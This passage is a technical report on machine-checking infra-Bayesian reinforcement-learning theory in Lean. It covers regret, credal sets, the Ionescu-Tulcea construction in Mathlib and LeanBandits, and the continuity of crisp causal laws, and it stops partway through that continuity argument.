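# Formalizing infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning: regret bounds and learnability theorems in proof assistants

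## Infra-Bayesian learning theory and machine-checked proof

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of agents that learn by acting. As in Bayesian theory, the agent has a collection of hypotheses about its surroundings, but each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed the theory since 2020, largely in forum posts with separate proof sections. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof written in its formal language. Formalizing, or mechanizing, a theorem here means rewriting its proof in that language until the program accepts it.

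Kosoy wants infra-Bayesian learning theory to produce learning algorithms with formal guarantees, so that one could prove in a mathematical model that an AI system will behave acceptably. Machine-checked proof is relevant because such a guarantee is only as reliable as its proof.

### Policies, environments and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent repeatedly acts and observes the result. Here the sets of possible actions and observations are both finite. A *history* is a finite sequence of action–observation pairs, and a *destiny* is an infinite one. A *policy* $\pi$ gives an action after each history. Policies may also randomize, but infra-Bayesian work mostly uses deterministic ones. An *environment* $\mu$ takes a history and the agent's next action, and gives a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy and an environment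 together generate a probability distribution $\mu^\pi$ over destinies, by a standard theorem of measure theory.

The agent's preferences come in as a momentary loss $\ell$, which assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The *discounted loss* of a destiny $h$ is

$$L_\gamma(h) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\ell(h_{:t}),$$

where $h_{:t}$ is the history made of the first $t$ pairs of $h$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first hundred rounds carry about 63 per cent of the weight. As $\gamma$ tends to 1, any fixed number of early rounds comes to count for almost nothing.

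The *regret* of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted loss minus the least expected discounted loss that any policy achieves there:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[L_\gamma] - \min_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi'}}[L_\gamma].$$

Regret compares the agent with one that knew the environment from the start. If the agent has a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment, its *Bayesian regret* is its average regret under that prior.

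Gelb (2025), in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, explains these notions with a bandit problem in which a bird steps on levers to get seeds. In a version with two levers, lever 2 fails to give seeds half the time, while lever 1 fails with probability 0.2 in environment $\mu$ and 0.8 in environment $\nu$. The bird considers the two environments equally likely. Its loss is 1 in a round without seeds and 0 otherwise.

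If the bird always steps on lever 2, it loses 0.5 in either environment. No policy does better in $\nu$, so the regret there is 0. In $\mu$, always stepping on lever 1 would lose only 0.2, so the regret is 0.3. The Bayesian regret is therefore 0.15, and by symmetry it is the same for always stepping on lever 1. The bird could instead try lever 1 once, stay with it if seeds come, and otherwise switch to lever 2 for good. In $\mu$ the trial misleads it with probability 0.2, which gives a regret of $0.06\gamma$. In $\nu$ the trial round adds $0.3(1-\gamma)$ to the regret, and the bird is again misled with probability 0.2, so the regret is $0.3(1-\gamma) + 0.06\gamma$. The Bayesian regret of this policy is $0.15 - 0.09\gamma$, or about 0.061 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

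After one trial, the bird is still wrong a fifth of the time. With fifty trials and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.0002 by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean). At $\gamma = 0.999$ those fifty rounds carry 4.9 per cent of the weight, so the regret is about 0.015 in $\nu$ and negligible in $\mu$. If the number of trials grows slowly enough as $\gamma$ tends to 1, both regrets tend to 0. A class of environments is *learnable* if some family of policies makes the regret tend to 0 in every environment in the class. Some classes are not learnable because they contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo.

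### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The bird had the advantage of knowing that the truth was either $\mu$ or $\nu$. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. For a Bayesian with countably many hypotheses, it means that the prior gives the true environment positive probability. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the agent's predictions then converge to what actually happens under the policy it follows.

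Without the condition, the predictions can stay bad forever. The expository sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which includes Gelb's introduction, opens with an essay on this problem, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). The essay gives a simple example. An observer assumes that coin flips are independent, with an unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. Laplace's rule then gives heads the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ flips. Suppose the coin in fact gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, the observer has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before eight tails in a row. After 31 flips, the probability is again 2/3, just before 32 tails. The same error keeps recurring because each run is twice as long as the last.

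The essay argues that an agent smaller than its world can't avoid a poor choice of hypotheses. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent, other agents that may be modelling it, and a great deal else. A commenter objected that learning a hypothesis does not always require simulating it. Suppose one hypothesis labels every graph with the size of its largest clique (a set of vertices that are all joined to one another), and another labels it with the size of its largest independent set (a set of vertices of which no two are joined). Both labels are intractable to compute in general, but a single query separates the hypotheses, since the complete graph on $n$ vertices gets the label $n$ from the first and 1 from the second. The answer in the thread was that such cases are contrived, because a class that people can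 write down and an algorithm can feasibly learn is unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the open world, but the objection stands for small, closed problems.

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave parts of the world unspecified. In a March 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described a world that is an infinite sequence of bits. A hypothesis might state that every even-numbered bit is zero and leave the odd ones unspecified. Any single probability distribution would also make predictions about the odd bits, so the hypothesis is represented by the set of all distributions under which the even bits are zero. This is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of distributions, meaning one that contains its own limits and mixtures. When there are only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them, such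 as 0.3 to 0.45.

Daniel Filan, the host, asked why an agent should not put a distribution over the members of the set and remain Bayesian. Kosoy answered that the mixture is itself a single distribution, so it makes the predictions the agent wanted to avoid. An agent with bounded computing power can only use mixtures of bounded complexity, but the odd-numbered bits may be uncomputable.

An agent that can't average over the set needs another rule for choosing a policy. Infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case, picking the policy whose largest expected loss over the set is smallest. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the rule with a bet. A predictor named Omega asks one of two yes–no questions, where all four combinations of true answers are equally likely. A right answer wins \$1.10 and a wrong one costs \$1. Bob, a Bayesian who treats Omega's choice of question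 as unrelated to whether he will be right, expects to gain five cents and bets. But Omega knows the true answers, can foresee Bob's, and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he is right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, and he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, fixes the probabilities of the true answers but leaves Omega's choice open. Whatever bet she considers, her credal set contains a distribution under which she loses money on average, so she refuses to bet, which costs nothing.

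The definition of regret changes along with the decision rule, as the lever example shows. Lever 2 still fails half the time, but lever 1 now fails with a probability that can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 and can change from round to round. An averaging agent that took the midpoint, 0.4, would choose lever 1. An agent using the worst-case rule compares 0.7 with 0.5 and chooses lever 2. The *infra-regret* of a policy is its worst-case expected loss minus the least worst-case expected loss that any policy achieves. Always choosing lever 1 has an infra-regret of 0.2. Always choosing lever 2 has an infra-regret of 0, even if lever 1 in fact fails only one time in ten, in which case the ordinary regret would be 0.4.

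A bound on infra-regret therefore gives a different guarantee from a classical bound. If the true environment lies in the set, the agent's expected loss is at most the best worst-case value plus the infra-regret. That loss may still be far above the loss of an agent that knew more about the environment. The true environment must also lie inside at least one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is much weaker than requiring a hypothesis to match the environment exactly, but relying on it means using vaguer hypotheses and accepting poorer guarantees.

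### Names, dates and one convention

Statisticians and philosophers were studying sets of probabilities before infra-Bayesianism, under the heading of imprecise probability. The largest value over such a set is usually called the upper envelope, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty was connecting this idea to reinforcement learning. LessWrong's page *Infra-Bayesianism* dates the introduction to her and Appel's original sequence to 26 August 2020. Those posts use objects more general than credal sets, because updating each distribution in a set separately can leave the agent unwilling to carry out its earlier plan. Credal sets are the "crisp" special case.

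*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began to appear in May 2025, presents the material again in five parts and limits the first four to credal sets. It covers the motivation, classical reinforcement learning, learnability, decision processes whose transitions are sets of distributions, and finally problems in which something predicts the agent.

From here on, this report follows the convention of the newer sequence, which uses losses, the maximum over the set, and the prefix "supra" for the decision processes. The 2020 posts use rewards, the minimum over the set, and the prefix "infra". Setting loss equal to one minus reward converts each version into the other, exchanging maxima and minima and reversing the inequalities. The theory itself and infra-regret keep the "infra" prefix.

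### What a proof assistant checks

In Lean, the proof assistant that appears most often below, a theorem and its proof look like this:

```lean
theorem regret_nonneg (Policy : Type) (loss : Policy → ℝ)
    (best : Policy) (h : ∀ p : Policy, loss best ≤ loss p)
    (q : Policy) : 0 ≤ loss q - loss best :=
  sub_nonneg.mpr (h q)
```

The keyword `theorem` introduces a claim, here named `regret_nonneg`. Each bracket introduces an object or assumption used in the claim. `Policy : Type` means that `Policy` can be any type (roughly Lean's counterpart of a set). `loss : Policy → ℝ` is a function from policies to real numbers, and `best` is one particular policy. The next bracket is an assumption, labeled `h`, that for every (`∀`) policy `p`, the loss of `best` is at most the loss of `p`. Then `q` is an arbitrary policy. The conclusion, which follows the colon outside the brackets, is that the loss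 of `q` minus the loss of `best` is at least zero. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which applies `h` to `q` and uses the library lemma `sub_nonneg` ($0 \le a - b$ exactly when $b \le a$).

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, and a small program called the kernel checks that the term has that type. The rest of the system, including any AI model that writes proofs, can be unreliable because the kernel checks its output. Users still have to trust the kernel, but they can run a proof through more than one. Several independent kernels exist, as Lean's creator points out in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026).

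The user also takes some axioms on trust. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a work with machine-checked statistical guarantees, lists the usual three: propositions that imply each other are equal, one may choose an element from any nonempty type, and related elements become equal in the quotient. A proof can also contain `sorry`, which stands in for a missing argument. *Learn then Bet* uses it openly to state each result before proving it, and a separate tool then confirms that the finished version has the same statement and definitions.

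The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. According to *AIProver* (2026), Lean mechanically certifies that the formal text is well formed and that the proof proves it, but fidelity to the source needs a judge. The theorem above, for example, has "regret" in its name but doesn't mention environments, histories or discounting, and it would hold just as well if `Policy` and `loss` had nothing to do with reinforcement learning. It also assumes that a best policy exists. The informal definition of regret makes the same assumption implicitly by writing "min", and in the infinite setting the existence of that minimum requires a nontrivial proof. A mechanization must either supply that proof or state the minimum's existence as an explicit assumption.

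Readers' comments point out two slips in Gelb's introduction, only one of which Lean's type checker would catch. Gelb defines momentary loss as a function of the whole history, but the formula for total loss applies it to the latest observation alone. Lean would reject that formula because an observation is not a history. The other slip is a claim that the standard distance between probability distributions on a finite set comes from Euclidean length, when it is half the sum of the absolute differences. Lean would accept this as a statement, and the error would surface only when somebody tried to prove it. Neither slip damages the results that depend on it, and errors this small are probably typical of what formalizing the expository posts would turn up.

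Existing libraries already contain much of the work that any mechanization needs. Lean's main library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026, according to Cameron Freer's lecture slides *Lean* (2026). It covers measure theory, topology and analysis, among many other subjects, though Freer adds that ambitious projects still have to build missing foundations themselves. Isabelle is an older system. Its most common form, Isabelle/HOL, uses a simpler logic that, unlike Lean's, does not let a type depend on a value. Users publish their developments in the refereed Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). Rocq, known until recently as Coq, has a logic close to Lean's.

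### Has anyone mechanized an infra-Bayesian result?

No infra-Bayesian definition or theorem appears to have been machine-checked. Searches of the web and arXiv on 5 December 2026, with queries aimed at Lean's package index, GitHub, the AFP and LessWrong, found none. However, the AFP query returned no AFP pages, the GitHub query returned mostly copies of Mathlib and unrelated packages, and the searches did not use either site's own search function. A small, unannounced repository could easily exist.

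The closest work comes from Kosoy's own research group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Mayer's *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) answers a question about string prediction that Kosoy had left open. Kosoy measures how repetitive a string is in two ways, by the shortest description that copies earlier letters along evenly spaced positions, and by the smallest program that builds the string by interleaving pieces. She had shown that for strings of length $n$, the first measure exceeds the second by at most a factor of order $n^{1/3}$. Mayer proves that the right exponent is 1/4. The Lean formalization covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step of the paper's own argument, except some comparisons that rest on other people's results. It also includes one of Kosoy's earlier theorems. AI agents found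 the proofs and wrote the Lean code. Mayer checked the main definitions and statements, since Lean's kernel cannot verify that they express the intended mathematics.

So the group has the people and tools for this kind of work. But Mayer's strings are deterministic, no agent acts on them, and the formalization uses no credal sets, so almost none of that Lean code would carry over.

Two other works are not mechanizations, though they could be mistaken for them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The program uses the older convention of rewards and minima, and its tests show how the agent behaves on chosen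 problems but do not prove a theorem about it. The formalizing in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* is done with pen and paper, and its search for a mathematical setting in which the logic would work was unsuccessful.

Machine-checked proofs exist elsewhere in alignment theory. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a package in Lean's index, verifies a protocol in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean* is closer to the mathematics needed here and includes a proof about when stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, can be optimal.

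## Probability measures on infinite histories of interaction

Regret averages the loss over $\mu^\pi$, so a mechanization has to construct this distribution over destinies before it can state anything about regret. For finite histories, multiplication is enough. Write $A$ and $O$ for the sets of actions and observations, and $\mu(o \mid h, a)$ for the probability of observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. A history $h$ with the pairs $(a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_n,o_n)$ has probability

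$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_t = \pi(h_{:t-1})]\;\mu(o_t \mid h_{:t-1}, a_t),$$

where the factor $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the policy picks $a_t$ at that point and 0 if it does not.

In a variant of the earlier example of the bird with two levers, lever 1 can run low. It gives seeds with probability 0.8, except in the round right after it has given some, when the probability is 0.4. Lever 2 gives seeds with probability 0.5. The bird starts with lever 1, stays there after seeds, and otherwise moves to lever 2.

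| Round 1 | Round 2 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lever 1, seeds | lever 1, seeds | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| lever 1, seeds | lever 1, nothing | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| lever 1, nothing | lever 2, seeds | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| lever 1, nothing | lever 2, nothing | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

The other twelve of the sixteen two-round histories have probability 0, because each contains a pull that this policy would not make. The expected loss is 0.2 in round 1 and 0.58 in round 2. The probabilities in the first two rows add up to 0.8, the probability of seeds in round 1, so the two-round distribution agrees with the one-round distribution. The extension to infinitely many rounds depends on this agreement.

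### From finite to infinite histories

An infinite product typically gives every single destiny probability 0, so the measure has to give probabilities to sets of destinies instead. The simplest are *cylinders*, for which finitely many rounds determine whether a destiny belongs, as with "seeds in round 1". "Seeds infinitely often" is not a cylinder, because no finite number of rounds determines it.

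The construction uses Markov kernels. A *Markov kernel* from $X$ to $Y$ assigns to each point of $X$ a probability measure on $Y$, so that the probability of each measurable subset of $Y$ is a measurable function of the point. The policy and environment together give one kernel per round, which maps the history so far to the distribution of the next action–observation pair. The *composition-product* $\kappa \otimes \eta$ gives the joint distribution of a draw from $\kappa$ and a draw from $\eta$, where $\eta$ takes as input the first draw and everything that came before it.

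The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends a chain of such kernels to infinity. Let $X_0, X_1, \dots$ be measurable spaces, and for each $n$ let $\kappa_n$ be a Markov kernel from $X_0 \times \dots \times X_n$ to $X_{n+1}$. Then there is exactly one Markov kernel $\xi$ from $X_0$ to $X_1 \times X_2 \times \cdots$ such that, for every $n \ge 1$, the first $n$ coordinates under $\xi$ have the distribution

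$$\kappa_0 \otimes \kappa_1 \otimes \dots \otimes \kappa_{n-1}.$$

In the bird example, every $X_n$ is $A \times O$, and $X_0$ corresponds to the first round. After history $h$, the kernel $\kappa_n$ assigns the pair $(a,o)$ the probability $\mathbf{1}[a = \pi(h)]\,\mu(o \mid h, a)$. The theorem holds for any measurable spaces $X_n$.

*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) follows a standard textbook proof. The finite products fix the probability of each cylinder. Carathéodory's extension theorem extends these probabilities to a measure, provided that they tend to 0 along any cylinders $C_1 \supseteq C_2 \supseteq \cdots$ with no sequence in common. Suppose that for some such cylinders the probabilities stayed at or above some $\varepsilon > 0$. The probability of $C_n$ is the average, over the next coordinate $x_1$, of its probability given $x_1$. These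 conditional probabilities never increase with $n$, and the average of their limits is at least $\varepsilon$, so some $x_1$ keeps all of them at or above $\varepsilon$. Repeating the argument from $x_1$ gives $x_2$, and so on. Each $C_n$ depends on finitely many coordinates, and once the sequence has fixed those, the conditional probability of $C_n$ is either 0 or 1. Since it is at least $\varepsilon$, it must be 1, so the sequence lies in every $C_n$, which contradicts the assumption that the cylinders have no sequence in common.

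When $A$ and $O$ are finite, the extension has a shorter proof. The space of destinies is then compact and cylinders are closed, so if a decreasing sequence of cylinders $C_n$ has empty intersection, some $C_n$ is already empty and has probability 0. One could prove the extension from scratch this way for the infra-Bayesian case alone, but the general theorem is already in Mathlib.

### What made the Lean proof hard

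Mathlib represents a kernel as a function from points to measures, together with a proof that the function is measurable. Degenne (2025) notes in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* that this proof is trivial on a finite set where every subset is measurable, because every function on such a set is measurable. The kernels are therefore easy to define, but composing them caused difficulties.

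Marion observes that dots in an informal proof are usually a sign of difficulty, and this theorem has them in its statement. On paper, $(\kappa \otimes \eta) \otimes \xi$ and $\kappa \otimes (\eta \otimes \xi)$ are the same kernel, but in Lean the first gives values in $(Y \times Z) \times T$ and the second in the different type $Y \times (Z \times T)$. An equation between the two kernels is therefore not well-formed without a map that moves the brackets.

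Histories in Lean require explicit conversions between types. Lean indexes rounds 0 to $n$ by the type `Iic n`, whose elements are numbers packaged with proofs that they are at most $n$. A block of rounds from 1 to $a$ and a block from $a+1$ to $b$ are functions on different index types, so joining them requires an explicit map. The space `X n` can also vary with the round $n$. Lean then rejects an element of `X (1 + n)` where `X (n + 1)` is required, even though the two indices are equal, unless the author supplies a proof of the equality and uses it to convert the element.

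Marion avoided most of this by making every kernel start and end with a complete history. For any $a$ and $b$, the kernel $\eta_{a,b}$ takes a history up to time $a$ to a distribution over histories up to time $b$. If $b \le a$, it just cuts the history short. Otherwise it keeps the history and adds one round at a time, by the rule

$$\eta_{a,b+1} = (\mathrm{id} \times \kappa_b) \circ \eta_{a,b},$$

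where $\mathrm{id}$ copies the history so far and $\kappa_b$ draws the next round. The equation $\eta_{b,c} \circ \eta_{a,b} = \eta_{a,c}$ now makes sense exactly as written. The maps that join blocks still exist, but only inside the definition, where users of the library do not have to deal with them.

The proof of the Carathéodory condition needed a similar change. Fixing $x_1$, then $x_2$, and so on leaves sets of sequences that start at later and later coordinates, each of which would need its own index type. Marion instead works with functions defined on whole sequences and overwrites the first coordinates when integrating.

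The result is a family of kernels called `traj`, which for each $a$ map a history up to time $a$ to a distribution over infinite sequences that continue it. This is stronger than the textbook theorem, and the extra strength is useful in learning theory. Marion also proves that the conditional expectation of a function, given the first rounds, is its expectation under `traj` started from those rounds. A regret proof needs this fact when it splits an expectation at some round. For arbitrary spaces, Marion could not prove that a continuation of a history $x$ begins with $x$ almost surely, because the set of sequences that begin differently may not be measurable. The proof has to use an identity between joint distributions instead. When $A$ and $O$ are finite, that set is a cylinder, so the almost-sure statement can be proved directly.

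Johannes Hölzl had proved the theorem earlier in Isabelle/HOL, whose simpler logic required him to use one space $X$ for all rounds. His kernels take whole infinite sequences as input, which eliminates the index types. Marion considers this less natural for building Markov chains, since one must supply an entire sequence and then ignore most of it. But an infra-Bayesian agent has the same sets of possible actions and observations in every round, so Isabelle's restriction to one space would not limit this layer.

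### Algorithms and environments in LeanBandits

Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, built a framework for learning agents on top of the theorem. Their library, LeanBandits, continues as Lean Machine Learning, and Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a release from 1 December 2026. With `A` and `O` in place of the library's own letters, and without the conditions that make the kernels and measures probabilistic, the two central definitions are:

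```lean
structure Algorithm (A O : Type) where
  policy : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Iic n → A × O) A
  p0 : Measure A

structure Environment (A O : Type) where
  feedback : (n : ℕ) → Kernel ((Iic n → A × O) × A) O
  ν0 : Kernel A O
```

A `structure` is a package of named components. The type `Iic n → A × O` consists of histories from round 0 to round $n$. `policy` gives a distribution over the next action after each such history, and `p0` gives the distribution of the first action. `feedback` maps the history and the action just chosen to a distribution over observations, and `ν0` maps the first action to a distribution over the first observation.

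LeanBandits combines the two into a `stepKernel`, which takes a history to the distribution of the next pair, and applies the Ionescu-Tulcea construction to get `trajMeasure`, a measure on infinite sequences of pairs. Most theorems in the library assume only a property called `IsAlgEnvSeq`, as Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* explains, and do not mention this measure. The property holds for a sequence of random actions and a sequence of random observations, on any probability space, if the first action has the right distribution and every later action and observation has the right conditional distribution given the past. One theorem shows that the actions and observations have this property under `trajMeasure`, so such sequences exist. Another shows that any two pairs of sequences with the property have the same joint distribution, so a proof can use any such pair.

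The library obtains conditional distributions from Mathlib's disintegration theorem, which Degenne formalized. The theorem splits the joint distribution of two random variables $X$ and $Y$ into the distribution of $X$ and a kernel that gives the distribution of $Y$ for each value of $X$. It requires $Y$ to take values in a standard Borel space, such as the real line or any finite set. The kernel is unique only up to a set of $X$-values with probability 0.

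Under $\pi$, the bird never starts with lever 2, so lever 2's chance of giving seeds in round 1 doesn't affect $\mu^\pi$. Raising that chance from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a different environment with the same $\mu^\pi$, so the measure doesn't determine the environment. The two environments give different measures only under a policy that might start with lever 2. Regret compares policies in one environment, so a mechanization of infra-Bayesian regret has to keep the environment as an object and compute the measure from it.

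### Fitting the library to infra-Bayesian definitions

Infra-Bayesian texts define a policy on all finite histories at once, including the empty one. With finite types `A` and `O` in which every subset is measurable, the following sketch (not compiled code) translates those definitions into the library's:

```lean
abbrev Policy (A O : Type) := List (A × O) → A
abbrev Env (A O : Type) := List (A × O) → A → PMF O

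def toAlg (π : Policy A O) : Algorithm A O :=
  detAlgorithm (fun n h => π (asList n h)) sorry (π [])

def toEnv (μ : Env A O) : Environment A O where
  feedback n := ⟨fun p => (μ (asList n p.1) p.2).toMeasure, sorry⟩
  h_feedback := sorry
  ν0 := ⟨fun a => (μ [] a).toMeasure, sorry⟩
  hp0 := sorry

def law (μ : Env A O) (π : Policy A O) : Measure (ℕ → A × O) :=
  trajMeasure (toAlg π) (toEnv μ)
```

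A history is now a list of pairs, with `[]` for the empty one. `PMF O` is Mathlib's type of probability distributions that assign a probability to each outcome, and `toMeasure` converts one into a measure. `fun` defines a function, starting with its arguments, and `p.1` and `p.2` are the history and the action in the pair `p`. The helper `asList`, which somebody would have to write, turns a history on `Iic n` into a list of $n+1$ pairs. The library's `detAlgorithm` builds an algorithm from a rule for the next action, a proof that the rule is measurable, and a first action. Three of the five `sorry`s stand for measurability proofs, which are immediate on finite sets. The other two stand for proofs that probabilities add up to 1, which `PMF` guarantees.

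The existence and uniqueness theorems apply to `law` unchanged, and so does the library's definition of an environment, because `feedback` receives the whole history. The bandit results use the special case `stationaryEnv`, where the observation depends only on the last action. `law` also puts every $\mu^\pi$ on the same space, `ℕ → A × O`, which is necessary for a theory that collects these measures into sets.

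The product formula from the start of this section would need its own proof, by induction on the number of rounds. The library also lacks discounted loss, since it defines regret for bandits as an undiscounted sum of rewards up to a fixed time. Discounted loss is easy to add, because two destinies that agree for $n$ rounds differ in discounted loss by at most $\gamma^n$, so finite histories determine the expected loss to any desired accuracy.

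The library's `Algorithm` type also includes randomized policies, so defining infra-regret by minimizing over it would be a mistake. Suppose there is one round, exactly one of the two levers gives seeds, and the hypothesis does not specify which. Either deterministic policy has a worst-case expected loss of 1. Choosing by a fair coin toss reduces this to 0.5, because each environment in the set fixes the good lever independently of the coin. The minimum over `Algorithm` therefore differs from the minimum over `Policy`, and a theorem about one need not hold for the other. In a single environment the distinction would not matter, since some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomized one.

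Partial policies need the most work. The infra-Bayesian posts of 2020 use policies that give an action after only some histories, and the interaction ends when it reaches a history without one. Suppose the bird's policy is to pull lever 1 and then, only if it got nothing, lever 2. The interaction ends after one round if lever 1 gives seeds, which has probability 0.8. Otherwise it ends after two rounds, and lever 2 gives either seeds or nothing, each with overall probability 0.1. An `Algorithm` cannot stop, because it must supply a next action after every history.

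One way around this is to add a "stopped" action, after which the environment returns a fixed observation forever. Every outcome is then infinite and the existing theorems apply, but both the action set and the environments have to change. The alternative is to extend the partial policy arbitrarily to a full one and use only the probabilities of the histories where the partial policy stops. These probabilities do not depend on the extension because, by the product formula, the probability of an $n$-round history involves only the policy's actions after the history's shorter initial segments, and all extensions agree on those actions. For partial policies that always stop within some fixed number of rounds, the second method is probably less work, since it leaves the library's types unchanged and needs only one extra lemma.

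## Credal sets, causal laws and their continuity

Infra-regret compares worst cases over sets of distributions. This makes sense only if the worst case exists and some policy minimizes it. The third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* derives both facts from five lemmas and two propositions. The conclusions are right, but a proof assistant would reject several of the steps, and one of them is a real gap.

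### Distances between destinies, distributions and sets

Let $t(h,h')$ be the number of rounds before two different destinies $h$ and $h'$ first disagree. Their distance is

$$d(h,h') = \beta^{\,t(h,h')}$$

for some fixed $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the distance from a destiny to itself is 0. With $\beta = 1/2$, destinies that agree for exactly ten rounds are 1/1024 apart. The published version writes $\gamma$ for this base, the same letter as the discount factor. A mechanization should keep the two separate, because learnability lets the discount factor tend to 1 and the metric should not change along the way.

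For a compact metric space $X$, let $\Delta X$ be the set of probability measures on $X$, and write $m(f)$ for the expectation of $f$ under $m$. Measures $m_n$ converge *weakly* to $m$ if $m_n(f)$ tends to $m(f)$ for every continuous $f$. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also called the Wasserstein metric, puts a number on this:

$$d_{KR}(m,m') = \sup_f\,|m(f)-m'(f)|,$$

where $f$ ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, which satisfy $|f(x)-f(y)| \le d(x,y)$.

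The main text of the sequence introduces a different metric, total variation, which for finite sets is half the sum of the absolute differences. It would be the wrong choice for destinies. Suppose the policy $\pi_n$ follows $\pi$ for $n$ rounds and then pulls the other lever. No destiny is possible under both policies, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1 for every $n$, and the proposition that laws are continuous in the policy would be false. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is at most $\beta^n$, and the published proofs use that metric.

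A *credal set* over $X$ is a nonempty, convex subset of $\Delta X$ that is closed under weak limits. The sequence's definition leaves out "nonempty", but the condition is needed because the empty set is also closed and convex and has no worst case. The *Hausdorff distance* $d_H(\theta,\theta')$ between two credal sets is the smallest $r$ such that every member of either set is within $r$ of some member of the other.

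A hypothesis starts from a nonempty set $E$ of environments. The *crisp causal law* generated by $E$ is, in the notation of *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, the map

$$\Lambda_E(\pi) = \overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{\mu^\pi : \mu \in E\},$$

where $\mathrm{ch}$ adds all finite mixtures and the bar adds all limits.

The mixtures are of distributions over whole destinies, which is easy to get wrong in code. Let $E$ contain two environments, one where lever 1 fails with probability 0.1 in every round and one where it fails with probability 0.7, and let the bird always pull lever 1. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives probability 0.4 to a failure in round 1 and 0.25 to failures in both of the first two rounds. An environment where the lever fails with probability 0.4 in every round gives these events probabilities 0.4 and 0.16. No other mixture of the two distributions gives 0.4 in round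 1, so this environment's distribution is outside $\Lambda_E(\pi)$. A Lean definition that mixed the environments round by round would describe a different hypothesis.

The expected loss of a policy under a law, on which infra-regret is based, is the worst case over the credal set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[L] = \max_{m \in \Lambda(\pi)} m(L).$$

### Why the worst case exists

Lemma 1 states that destinies form a compact metric space. The space of destinies is a product of copies of the finite set $A \times O$, so it is compact in the product topology by Tychonoff's theorem. The proof then shows that each ball in the metric $d$ is a cylinder, which is open in the product topology. Every set that is open under $d$ is therefore open in the product topology, so the space is also compact under $d$.

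By Lemma 3, $m \mapsto m(f)$ is continuous for each continuous $f$. For a 1-Lipschitz $f$, this follows from the definition of $d_{KR}$. Rescaling extends the result to any Lipschitz function, and every continuous function on a compact space is a uniform limit of Lipschitz ones.

The published proof that every continuous $f$ attains its maximum over a credal set (Lemma 4) relies on credal sets being compact "by definition", but the definition only makes them closed. They are compact because they are closed subsets of $\Delta X$, which is compact when $X$ is. This last fact is a substantial theorem and the deepest one in the argument. The published proof never mentions it, but it is available in Mathlib.

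### The gap in the continuity proof

Proposition 1 states that every crisp causal law is continuous, meaning that if $\pi_n \to \pi$ then $\Lambda(\pi_n) \to \Lambda(\pi)$ in the Hausdorff distance. Policies converge when, for each $T$, all but finitely many of them agree with the limit on every history of fewer than $T$ rounds.

Suppose $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree on those histories. By the product formula, $\mu^\pi$ and $\mu^{\pi'}$ give equal probability to each cylinder $D$ that fixes the first $T$ rounds. Let $g$ be 1-Lipschitz. Two destinies in $D$ are at most $\beta^T$ apart, so $g$ varies by at most $\beta^T$ on $D$, and its integrals over $D$ under the two measures differ by at most $\beta^T\mu^\pi(D)$. Adding up over the finitely many cylinders gives

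$$|\mu^\pi(g) - \mu^{\pi'}(g)| \le \beta^T.$$

So $\mu^{\pi_n}$ converges to $\mu^\pi$ for each environment $\mu$ in $E$. From this the published proof infers directly that the credal sets converge.

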